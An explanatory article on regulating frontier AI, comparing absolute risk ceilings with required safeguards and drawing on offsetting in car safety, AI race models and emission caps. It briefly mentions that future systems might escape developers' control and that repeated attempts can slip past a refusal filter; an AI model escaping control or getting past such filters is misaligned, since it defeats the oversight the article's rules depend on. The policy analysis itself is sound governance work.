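# Absolute risk ceilings and safeguard requirements for frontier AI

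## Two kinds of safety rule: limits on risk and required safeguards

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI systems, at present mostly built around large language models, that match or surpass the most capable existing systems. They can write software, find security flaws and explain laboratory procedures. Someone could use the same abilities to attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon, and some researchers worry that later systems may escape their developers' control. A regulator, or a developer setting rules for itself, can limit these dangers with either of two kinds of rule. A *risk ceiling* limits the risk that may remain after the developer has applied whatever protective measures it chooses. A *safeguard requirement* requires a named protective measure, or a named strength of protection, without specifying how much risk may remain.

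Suppose a developer wants to release a language model that can guide an untrained person through some of the steps in growing a dangerous virus. The developer uses a filter to refuse such requests, guards the model's weights (the learned numbers, which a thief could use to run the model without the filter), and monitors accounts for suspicious use. A regulator applying a risk ceiling wants to know how likely the model is, with these measures in place, to contribute to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people in the coming year. If the ceiling is 1 in 1,000 and the best estimate is 2 in 1,000, the developer may not release the model.

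A regulator enforcing a safeguard requirement might check, for example, that the filter stops at least 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing, that the protection of the weights reaches the prescribed security level, and that the monitoring is running. If the safeguards pass, the developer may release the model, even if nobody has estimated the chance of an attack.

Conversely, a much weaker model with no filter might carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, far below the ceiling, and still fail the checklist.

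### Risk and the rules for accepting it

*Risk* here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, over a stated period. Safety engineers distinguish the risk before protective measures from the risk after them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the first inherent risk and the second *residual risk*. A ceiling applies to the residual risk. If the virus model would carry a risk of 2 in 100 a year without any safeguards, and the safeguards together remove nine tenths of it, the residual risk is 2 in 1,000 a year, as in the example.

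Both rules are examples of a *risk acceptance criterion*, which is any rule, numerical or not, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions other criteria, including the consent of the people affected, the use of the best available technology, and the principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under ALARP, an operator has to keep reducing risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. ALARP alone does not fix the residual risk, since two operators can both comply and end up with quite different risks if only one of them has cheap measures available. Many industries therefore combine it with a ceiling. Risk above the ceiling is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and the operator must still reduce risk below the ceiling as far as is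 reasonably practicable.

The best-available-technology criterion is close to a pure safeguard requirement, since an inspector checks the equipment rather than the probability of harm. AI developers already describe much of their safety work as safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for models during research, close monitoring once staff use a model internally, and further protections against misuse when a model is released to the public. These measures would become safeguard requirements if a regulator made them compulsory.

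Koessler and colleagues add that the choice of criterion implies an ethical view, though regulators rarely state it. A limit on estimated harm leans towards a utilitarian view, because it puts outcomes before processes and general welfare before individual liberties.

### How to write a ceiling

A ceiling in its simplest form is an inequality:

P(harm of at least S within a year) ≤ p

P stands for probability, estimated with the safeguards in place. S is the severity at which a harm starts to count, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. The year is the period over which the harm may occur. The small p is the highest probability the regulator will accept. In the example, S is 1,000 deaths and p is 0.001.

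Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend much the same form, a "risk tolerance" of less than a given percentage chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. Other writers call this a risk threshold or a risk limit. Where severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues would describe the harm in words and give a number only for the probability. Their example, meant to illustrate the form and not to propose a figure, is a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

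A single inequality leaves much of the risk uncontrolled. If S is 1,000 deaths, for example, the ceiling applies to a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths but not to the certainty of one death a year, even though both have an expected toll of one death a year. Regulators who limit deaths therefore tend to set several pairs of S and p, with a lower probability for each larger number of deaths. The pairs form a line, which engineers call an F/N curve, on a graph with the number of deaths on one axis and the yearly frequency of at least that many deaths on the other. An activity complies if its own curve stays below the line.

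The period over which a risk limit applies also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months for AI because it suits the yearly business cycle, but they point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a twelve-month window would miss it. Risk also accumulates, so a developer that uses up a limit of 1 percent every year, with independent risks from year to year, runs a total risk of almost 10 percent over a decade.

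The regulator must also decide which harms to attribute to the system. At a minimum, it should count only harms that would not have happened without the model, but this test alone would include a vast number of remote effects. Koessler and colleagues consider a narrower rule that counts only direct harms, which would include an attack by a malicious user but not the harm to a worker whom an AI system displaces. The regulator also has to choose whether to count the total risk or only the marginal risk, which is the risk the system adds to a chosen baseline.

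### A severity definition is not a limit

Public documents about AI often give a large, precise number of deaths or dollars. This number is usually only the amount of harm S in the inequality, with no probability p, though it is easy to mistake for a ceiling.

*California SB 53* (2025, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA), a state law on frontier developers, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The words "foreseeable and material" refer loosely to likelihood. They exclude far-fetched dangers from the definition, but they don't set a level above which a risk is too high. A 1 in 10 chance of such an incident and a 1 in 1,000 chance would presumably both be catastrophic risks,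 and the definition makes neither unacceptable.

An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis put the threshold in the definition at more than 100 people. By September 2025, an Assembly analysis put it at more than 50. The change extended the law to smaller disasters, but neither version of the definition limited the probability of disaster that a developer may accept.

Developers use severity definitions in the same way. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main document on catastrophic risks, "severe harm" means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or one whose economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This tells a reader which harms the company has in view, though not how probable it will allow them to be. (The wording may not last: the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*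 reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the document.)

Industries that do state the missing probability, p, set very different values for it, even for accidents of the same severity. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK Health and Safety Commission deemed a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment set the corresponding figures at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which are 100,000 times lower.

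### From computing power to capability to risk

Regulators would ideally measure risk directly, but in practice most AI rules rely on proxies that are easier to observe. Koessler and colleagues describe training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a proxy for the model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Capabilities are more closely tied to risk than compute is, but they are harder to measure, and risk itself is harder still.

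Compute is relatively easy to use as a threshold because a developer knows roughly how many arithmetic operations a training run will take before it begins, and outsiders can check the figure afterwards. It serves as a proxy for capability because larger training runs have, so far, tended to produce more capable models. Under California's law, a "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This number determines which models the law covers, and it is suited to little more than that. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to respond to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. The experts disagreed about how large a role compute thresholds should play, and some thought them easy to game, but they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an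 unacceptable risk.

A model's capabilities are more closely tied to harm than the number of operations used to train it. Developers measure capabilities with evaluations, which are sets of tests of skills such as finding software flaws or answering questions about virology. The results are less certain than a count of operations, since a model may be able to do more than testers can get it to show. Even a perfect test would not measure risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. The same model, with the same test scores, would pose more risk in a country with poor disease surveillance and many violent groups than in one with good surveillance and few such groups.

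This gap can make thresholds too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. They warned that this can make thresholds too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm. But if the number of attackers grows or defences weaken, a once-cautious threshold can become too lax even though the model has not changed. Ziosi and colleagues found that reliance on capabilities was still prevalent in 2026. They also noted that some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, do not show up in tests of model performance.

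The commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit let them define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that thresholds based on compute, capability and risk differ widely in how reliably they track risk and how feasible they are to apply. It also cautioned that capability tests do not necessarily replace an estimate of risk.

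### Capability thresholds as triggers for safeguards

Most developers have settled on the middle of the chain, the *capability threshold*, which is a level of model ability at which stated safeguards become mandatory. Thresholds avoid a problem with the plain checklist, which requires the same protection for a weak model as for a dangerous one.

OpenAI applied such a threshold in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. The finding obliged OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. The description covers what the model is able to do, but includes no estimate of how often anyone would use that ability to cause harm or how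 much harm would follow.

Terms for these rules are used inconsistently. Schuett and colleagues note that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean an ability together with its safeguards, while others mean the ability alone. Schuett and colleagues reserve "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for levels of capability. A capability threshold with safeguards attached is a conditional safeguard requirement rather than a risk ceiling, even when it is called a risk threshold.

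Any such rule still implies some level of residual risk, whether or not its author has worked it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a graded review, argues that each of one developer's capability thresholds functioned as an implicit risk tolerance, and that the developer's stated aim of bringing risk to an "acceptable" level was too vague to test. The review recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

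Campos and colleagues show how the pieces fit together. A rule has three parts: the tolerated risk, the level of capability, and the strength of the safeguards at that level. Once any two of them are fixed, the third follows. In the virus example, let e be the share of the inherent risk that the safeguards remove. Then

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − e)

With an inherent risk of 0.02 and a ceiling of 0.001, e must be at least 0.95, so the actual safeguards, which removed 0.90 of the risk, fell short. A regulator could start from the ceiling, calculate the 0.95, and write only the safeguard requirement into the rules. The developer would then face a checklist based on a known level of risk.

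The calculation's accuracy depends on the model of risk behind it, and a tester cannot determine e from a filter's block rate alone. The filter in the example stops 99 percent of dangerous requests, but an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past it. To convert a block rate into a share of risk removed, an analyst has to know how persistent attackers are and what a single success is worth to them. This is why an inspector can verify a safeguard requirement fairly easily, while the residual risk remains in dispute.

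### The two questions

Suppose the developer's next model is more capable and carries an inherent risk of 4 in 100. The same safeguards, still removing nine tenths, leave a residual risk of 4 in 1,000, twice as much as before. Under an unchanged safeguard requirement, the developer remains in compliance and may even cite its excellent filter as the reason a stronger model is safe to release. Using a safety gain to justify more capability, use or exposure, which cancels some or all of the gain, is called *offsetting*. Campos and colleagues similarly warn that without a well-defined risk tolerance, risk can keep rising while safeguards become less and less adequate. A ceiling prevents offsetting, at least on paper, because it limits the residual risk itself. A regulator might also prevent it by demanding stronger safeguards at each new level of capability. The choice between the two kinds of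 rule depends on two questions, one of which is whether only a fixed ceiling can stop offsetting.

The other question is whether anyone can estimate AI risk well enough to enforce a ceiling. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that reliable methods were lacking, which made it hard to tell when a system had exceeded a risk threshold. With a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, an estimate wrong by a factor of ten could let through a model whose true risk is close to 1 in 100, or block one whose true risk is barely above 1 in 10,000.

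## How a safety gain can be spent on capability or scale

The inherent risk of an AI system depends on how dangerous the system is and on how much people use it. Keeping these two apart extends the formula from the virus example into a small model of offsetting:

R = N × k × (1 − s)

R is again the yearly residual risk, and s is the share of risk that the safeguards remove (e in the virus example). N is the scale of use as a multiple of the current scale. The yearly risk at the current scale without safeguards is k, which rises with capability. The numbers below are illustrative.

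The multiplication is a simplification. Doubling the number of users may not double the risk if the few people who would misuse the system already have access to it. Safeguards built for one model may also be less effective on a more capable one, so that s falls as k rises. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses a similar formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, in which the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction. In its driving example, slowing down reduces the hazard, choosing less dangerous roads reduces the exposure, and wearing a seat belt reduces the vulnerability. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability correspond roughly to k, N and 1 − s.

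### From a lower risk to a higher one

Suppose a developer starts with N = 1, k = 1% and s = 0.90, so R is 0.10%, or 1 in 1,000 a year. Its researchers then improve the safeguards until s is 0.95. The share of the risk that gets through falls from 10% to 5%, so R halves to 0.05%.

The developer then releases a more capable model, with k = 3%, behind the improved safeguards. R is now 0.15%, which is higher than at the start, even though the safeguards let through half as much as before. Keeping the old model and tripling its use would have had the same effect, because N and k enter the formula in the same way.

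The safety gain in this example is the fall in R from 0.10% to 0.05%. Offsetting is *partial* if the developer gives up some of the gain, as with a new model at k = 1.5%, where R is 0.075%. Offsetting is *full* at k = 2%, where R is back to 0.10%, and *more than full* at any higher k. The percentage offset is the risk added back divided by the risk removed, which is 50 percent at k = 1.5%, 100 percent at k = 2% and 200 percent at k = 3%. In general, a developer has fully offset a gain once N × k has grown by the same factor by which 1 − s has shrunk.

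A rise in k after the safeguards improve isn't always offsetting. If the developer would have released the k = 3% model even with the old safeguards, R would have been 0.30%, and the improvement has halved it. The rise is offsetting only if, without the safety gain, the developer would have released a weaker model or released it less widely, which is hard to establish from a record of releases alone.

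### The same numbers under different rules

The table compares what the developer may do under five rules, with N = 1 throughout. In the first four rows s is 0.95.

| Rule | What the developer may release | Resulting R |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed safeguard requirement, s at least 0.95 | Any model, including k = 3% | 0.15% at k = 3% |
| Ceiling of 0.10% | Up to k = 2% | Up to 0.10% |
| Slack ceiling of 0.20% | Up to k = 4% | Up to 0.20% |
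| Ceiling lowered from 0.10% to 0.075% | Up to k = 1.5% | Up to 0.075% |
| s at least 0.98 once k reaches 3% | k = 3%, with s = 0.98 | 0.06% |

The ceiling of 0.10% blocks the k = 3% model, but a developer that wants as much capability as the rule allows will go to k = 2%. The public is then only as safe as it was before the safeguards improved. A ceiling therefore limits the risk that offsetting can produce, but doesn't prevent offsetting. If the regulator has set the ceiling well above the current level of risk, that limit is also loose. At 0.20%, the developer can double the original risk and still comply.

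To keep any of the gain for the public, the regulator has to lower the ceiling as safeguards improve. A ceiling of 0.075% keeps half of the gain for the public, and one of 0.05% keeps all of it. But a developer that expects the regulator to tighten the limit after every improvement has less reason to improve its safeguards. A fixed ceiling gives a developer already at the limit a strong reason to improve them, since halving 1 − s doubles the k it may release. Under a fixed safeguard requirement, a developer that already passes gets nothing more from the regulator for doing better.

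The rule in the last row has no ceiling, yet R ends up lower than it began because the required strength of the safeguards rises faster than the danger. But the rule has gaps. A model just under the threshold, at k = 2.9%, may keep the weaker safeguards and carry a risk of 0.145%, which is higher than the 0.12% for a model at k = 6% with s = 0.98. The rule also doesn't account for how much a model is used, so if use of the k = 3% model triples, R rises from 0.06% to 0.18%.

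A regulator could close these gaps with more thresholds, and by tying them to use as well as capability. Carried all the way, this produces the requirement

s ≥ 1 − 0.10% / (N × k)

which is the ceiling of 0.10% converted into a safeguard requirement, as in the virus example. The regulator then also needs an estimate of k, and with it the main difficulty of enforcing a ceiling. So a ceiling isn't the only rule that can hold risk down, and a cruder rule that simply froze N and k would preserve the whole gain, at the cost of whatever good the better model might have done.

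### Peltzman and Wilde

The theory of offsetting grew out of research on cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several safety features compulsory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual braking systems among them. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman objected that these studies ignored how drivers respond to a safer car. He concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete" and that regulation had not reduced highway deaths. His data over time suggested that regulation had saved some occupants' lives but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

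The reasoning doesn't require drivers to be foolish. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set it out for airbags. Leaving out income and the price of the airbag, a driver chooses a speed that makes the following as large as possible:

V − P × L

V is the value of the time that speed saves, P the probability of an accident that causes injury, and L the loss from the injury. Going faster raises both V and P × L, and a rational driver stops speeding up when the next mile per hour would add as much to P × L as to V. An airbag lowers the chance of injury, especially at high speeds, so extra speed adds less to P × L and the driver may go faster. The same reasoning applies to tailgating and taking risks at junctions.

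How much of a safety gain a driver trades for speed depends on the driver's preferences. Winston and colleagues show that, in theory, a driver with an airbag could keep the whole safety benefit (no offsetting), trade some of it for speed (partial offsetting), trade all of it (full offsetting), or end up less safe than before (more than full offsetting). Energy economists study a similar response, the rebound effect, in which people use an appliance more when it becomes more efficient.

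Gerald Wilde's *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) makes the much stronger prediction that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk. This target is the level of risk that people accept or prefer, given what they see as the advantages and disadvantages of safe and unsafe behaviour (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011). In the notation above, R settles at the target, and any rise in s causes a matching rise in N × k. In the long run, people would fully offset every safety gain, and only measures that made them want less risk would save lives. A developer that always released the most capable model its ceiling allowed would behave much like Wilde's drivers, except that the regulator would have chosen the target.

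### What happened on the roads

Pedestrian and cyclist deaths provide a fairly clean test of the theory. Seat belts don't protect people outside the car, so if belts make drivers careless, these deaths should rise.

Peltzman's own evidence did not hold up well. *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* faulted his aggregated death rates and his proxy measures. Removing the proxies and adjusting for the involvement of cars and motorcycles led Peltzman's model to support the view that regulation had reduced deaths. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. Controlling for vehicle type and age, he linked the federal standards to substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile travelled and some reduction in fatal collisions with pedestrians.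 Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in data over time, but the engineering effects of the devices appeared to be much larger.

Economists later got a better experiment from seat belt laws, because American states adopted them in different years. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, followed all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful, so they used the laws to isolate changes in belt use that did not come from changes in danger. Some earlier studies had concluded that belt use raised deaths among people outside the car. Cohen and Einav reproduced some of these findings, but the effect became statistically insignificant once they corrected for the influence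 of danger on belt use.

They also estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well short of the federal government's figure of 5,536. Without extra deaths among pedestrians, the shortfall could equally mean that the official figure was too high or that drivers offset part of the gain by taking more risks.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended the same data to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among occupants. Most of their estimates showed no change in deaths among people outside the car. A few showed an increase, mainly those that weighted states by population and looked at states that had tightened an existing law. The economists acknowledge that this increase is consistent with risk compensation.

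The evidence for offsetting is stronger with antilock brakes, which help a driver avoid a crash in the first place. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* tested Wilde's theory by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without the brakes. The two groups had about the same overall crash rate but different kinds of crashes. The study identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Random assignment rules out the possibility that a certain sort of driver sought out the better brakes.

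The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, likewise described studies in which an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes almost completely cancelled the benefit of antilock brakes. One suspected reason was that drivers went faster. Winston and colleagues mention another possibility, that drivers did not use the brakes properly, which would not be offsetting.

Researchers in Oslo filmed traffic heading to the airport and matched the driving of 213 taxis to questionnaires that the drivers filled in on arrival (*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, 1997). Taxis with antilock brakes followed the car in front significantly more closely than taxis without them. They did not go faster, but the busy road may have prevented it. The difference in following distance supported the researchers' expectation that drivers would compensate more for equipment that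 prevents accidents than for equipment that only reduces injuries, such as airbags.

The evidence that drivers offset the safety gain from airbags is weaker than some accounts suggest. Winston and colleagues surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to accident records for 1992 to 1996. Neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, which they took as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But they had no data on driving speed, and only 16 of the accidents in the original sample caused an evident injury or worse. Their central estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20 percent, against an engineering prediction of up to 40 percent, which would mean drivers offset roughly half the gain. With a standard error of 25 percentage points, the data are compatible with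 anything from a cut of nearly 70 percent to a rise of nearly 30 percent, a range that includes both no offsetting and more than full offsetting.

Studies of airbags also have a selection problem. Injury claims rose after car makers introduced airbags, but Harless and Hoffer, in *Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment*, pointed out that at-risk drivers may have chosen cars with them. Winston and colleagues found the reverse in Washington, where airbag buyers tended to be safety-conscious.

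Drivers clearly respond to some dangers they can see. *Which is the more important for road safety* (Elvik, 2022) estimates from small-scale studies that drivers adapt to bends enough to remove about 70 percent of the added risk. If they reacted the same way when engineers straightened a road, the public would keep only about 30 percent of the expected safety gain.

Reviewers disagree about how common offsetting is. Winston and colleagues wrote that most tests of car safety policies had found it. *Behavioural Adaption*, a review for the UK Department of Transport that drew on more than a hundred publications, concluded there was little evidence that behavioural responses routinely reduce or cancel the effect of safety measures. Wilde's version, in which the offset is always full, is hard to reconcile with the seat belt results. Partial offsetting, larger for some devices than others, fits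 the studies better. Peltzman has since moderated his claim. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said the continuing debate is about how large the response is in specific cases.

### When developers compete

A driver who speeds up risks his own life, which gives him a reason to keep some of the safety gain. An AI developer collects the revenue from a more capable model, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. It also faces pressure from rivals. AI developers may therefore trade a larger share of a safety gain for capability or scale than drivers did in the road studies.

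Robert Trager and four co-authors built a model of this situation, the *safety-performance trade-off*. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) introduced an interactive version in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, and Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains the logic in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the model, each company faces a curve that gives the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system and a larger reward, provided no disaster happens first. Companies also want to outperform one another, so each has a reason to give up some safety for performance.

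Suppose that researchers discover a cheap way to make systems safer and tell every company about it. The discovery makes systems safer at any given level of performance, but it also lets each company push performance further, and each fears that its rivals will. If the companies are alike, they all raise performance equally, so none gains a lead but all take on more risk. In the model, this can cancel the entire benefit of the discovery. Modeling Cooperation notes that compensation can be a concern even without competition, particularly where the harm falls on outsiders and there is no regulation, but that competition often makes it worse.

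The result changes when companies reach what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. At the boundary, a company cannot use a safety gain to increase capability, so the whole gain reduces risk. For example, suppose that no developer can build anything beyond k = 3%, and that a developer starting at k = 1% and s = 0.90 always offsets safety gains as fully as it can. If s rises to 0.95, the developer moves to k = 2% and R stays at 0.10%. If s rises to 0.98, full offsetting would take k = 5%, but the developer has to stop at 3%, so R falls to 0.06%.

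Small improvements may therefore achieve nothing where a large one would help. Safety research may do the most good when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. Somewhat careful companies hold back some performance, and a small safety improvement can tempt them to use what they held back. This assumes that the boundary stays fixed. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement also helps researchers push the boundary outwards. Some of the gain would then be lost, though probably less than when companies operate far from the boundary.

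Safer technology can even raise total risk in this model, but only if the improvement carries over to all levels of performance and one particular mathematical formula determines who wins the competition. These assumptions are restrictive, and Modeling Cooperation calls the outcome plausible in the model but highly unlikely in practice. Competition is therefore a concern mainly because it could fully offset a safety gain, and much less because safety research could backfire.

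Other models of AI races suggest further ways a safety gain can be lost. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while a common hazard threatens both. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low, but not when it is high. A safety improvement that lowered the risk enough might therefore restart a race that fear had stopped. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), on which Trager also worked, finds that when a third party makes computing power cheaper, the effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with additional compute. Subsidising a developer often helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more so.

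These theoretical results all assume that companies weigh risk against reward fairly systematically. People in a laboratory race seem to do so less than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition but not with the level of risk or their personal attitudes to risk. If companies behave similarly, a developer that has fallen behind may take more risk whether or not its safeguards have recently improved. A ceiling would limit that risk too, as would a safeguard requirement that rises steeply enough with capability and use.

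## Emission caps, technology standards and the rebound effect

Environmental regulators have decades of experience with rules that require protective equipment and rules that limit total harm. They use three main instruments. A *technology standard* requires a particular device, such as a scrubber that removes sulphur dioxide from a coal-fired power station's smoke. An *intensity standard* limits emissions per unit of output, such as grams per kilometre for a car. A *cap* limits total emissions, usually through a fixed number of tradable permits, each allowing one tonne of emissions.

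### Three rules for the same power stations

Suppose a region's coal-fired power stations generate 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Without controls they emit 10 grams of sulphur dioxide per kilowatt-hour, or 100,000 tonnes a year, and the regulator wants to cut this to 10,000 tonnes. It could require a scrubber that removes 90 percent of the gas, set an intensity standard of 1 gram per kilowatt-hour, or issue 10,000 one-tonne permits. All three rules reach the target in the first year. The table shows total emissions under each rule, in tonnes, if the stations later generate twice as much electricity, switch to coal with twice as much sulphur, or do both.

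| Rule | First year | Output doubles | Sulphur doubles | Both double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubber that removes 90% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| At most 1 gram per kilowatt-hour | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 permits | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The scrubber removes nine tenths of the sulphur that enters it, so emissions rise with both output and the sulphur content of the coal. The intensity standard makes the stations compensate for dirtier coal but not for higher output. The permits hold total emissions at 10,000 tonnes regardless of output or sulphur content, so if output doubles, the stations have to cut emissions to half a gram per kilowatt-hour.

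In the offsetting model, the scale of use (N) corresponds to output, capability (k) to the sulphur in the coal, and safeguards (s) to the scrubber. A fixed safeguard requirement for AI therefore works like the scrubber rule. A limit on risk per hour of use would work like the intensity standard, since it would restrain a more dangerous model but let total risk grow with use.

Trading makes a cap cheaper to meet without changing the total. If one station can cut a tonne for $200 and another only for $500, the first can make the cut and sell its spare permit to the second for $350, leaving each $150 better off. But trading can also stop an invention from reducing emissions. If the stations voluntarily fit a new scrubber that removes 95 percent of the gas, emissions halve under the technology standard but stay at 10,000 tonnes under the cap, as long as someone still wants the spare permits.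 The invention then only makes permits cheaper.

### How much of an efficiency gain people use up

In the table, output doubles for no stated reason. An efficiency rule can itself raise output through the rebound effect, because a more efficient machine costs less to run. Economists measure the rebound as a share of the expected saving, like the percentage offset for safety gains. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient one should save 10. If people's responses add 1 kilowatt-hour back, the rebound is 10 percent. A rebound above 100 percent, known as backfire, means the improvement has raised energy use.

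Economists estimate the rebound effect for cars by measuring how much more people drive when the fuel cost per mile falls. If a 1 percent fall in that cost leads to 0.2 percent more driving, the rebound is about 20 percent. The effect is hard to isolate because people with long commutes have good reason to buy efficient cars, so a simple comparison of drivers would wrongly attribute their extra driving to the car's efficiency.

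*Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel* (Small and Van Dender, 2005) estimates equations for distance driven, the number of vehicles and fuel efficiency together, to account for two-way causation. Using data on US states for 1966 to 2001, it finds an average rebound of 4.5 percent in the short run and 22.2 percent in the long run, once people had fully adjusted. A simpler regression that ignored the two-way causation gave 8.5 and 34 percent.

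The rebound also shrank over time. At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001, Small and Van Dender estimated it at 2.2 percent in the short run and 10.7 percent in the long run. They attribute most of the decline to rising incomes, since richer drivers are less sensitive to the cost of fuel, though they could not establish this definitively. *Rebound 2007*, a later analysis of national data for 1966 to 2007, found that gasoline prices affected how much Americans drove but found no direct effect of fuel efficiency.

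Estimates for other places and machines are mostly similar. Gillingham and colleagues selected the studies with the most reliable designs, and most of these implied a direct rebound of 5 to 25 percent over the short and medium run. The rebound was around 10 percent for household electricity in Illinois, California and Connecticut, while a German study of driving found 46 percent. Most of these studies measure how people react to fuel prices, and drivers may react less to efficiency because, unlike prices, it isn't displayed at every filling station.

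Field evidence on household appliances is harder to interpret, because new appliances differ from old ones in more than efficiency. In one trial, households that received efficient washing machines washed only slightly more, which implies a rebound of about 6 percent. The new machines were also larger and gentler on clothes, which may explain some of the extra washing. A Mexican programme paid people to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. Electricity use fell by only 7 percent in households that replaced a refrigerator, and it rose in those that replaced an air conditioner. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that the new appliances were bigger or quieter, and that the payments left people with more to spend. Offsetting is similarly hard to measure when an AI developer puts better safeguards and greater capability into the same release.

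The main dispute is about the size of the rebound effect across the whole economy. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons suggested that more efficient use of energy might increase industrial energy use. Lower prices can offset part of a saving. If American cars burn less oil, the world price falls and other buyers use more. Gillingham and colleagues think this offsets perhaps 20 to 30 percent of a saving in the oil market, and they show that it can't offset all of the saving as long as buyers want more, and producers supply less, at a lower price. Backfire, a net increase in energy use, would have to come from economic growth, for instance if cheaper energy services draw investment into energy-intensive industries or an efficiency improvement leads to further inventions.

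The evidence on rebound from economic growth is poor. An early model by Harry Saunders could produce backfire, but it treated energy-intensive goods as perfect substitutes for other goods. The same kind of model would give no rebound if firms had to use energy and other inputs in fixed proportions. Simulations of the British economy have produced everything from a negative rebound to massive backfire. A few historical studies report backfire, but Gillingham and colleagues note that none appeared in an economics journal. A better reason to doubt these studies is that efficiency and energy use have both risen for a century, and nobody can observe the same century without the efficiency gains. Gillingham and colleagues give what they call a subjective assessment that the total rebound will seldom exceed 60 percent, made up of 30 percent from consumers' responses, 25 percent from lower energy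 prices and 5 percent from growth.

If these figures are roughly right, efficiency rules keep much of their energy savings even without a cap. Ordinary growth in demand often adds more to total energy use than rebound does. A 10 percent efficiency gain with a 25 percent rebound cuts energy use by 7.5 percent, but three years of unrelated 3 percent annual growth in demand would more than cancel that cut. A cap limits total energy use whether the increase comes from rebound or from growth.

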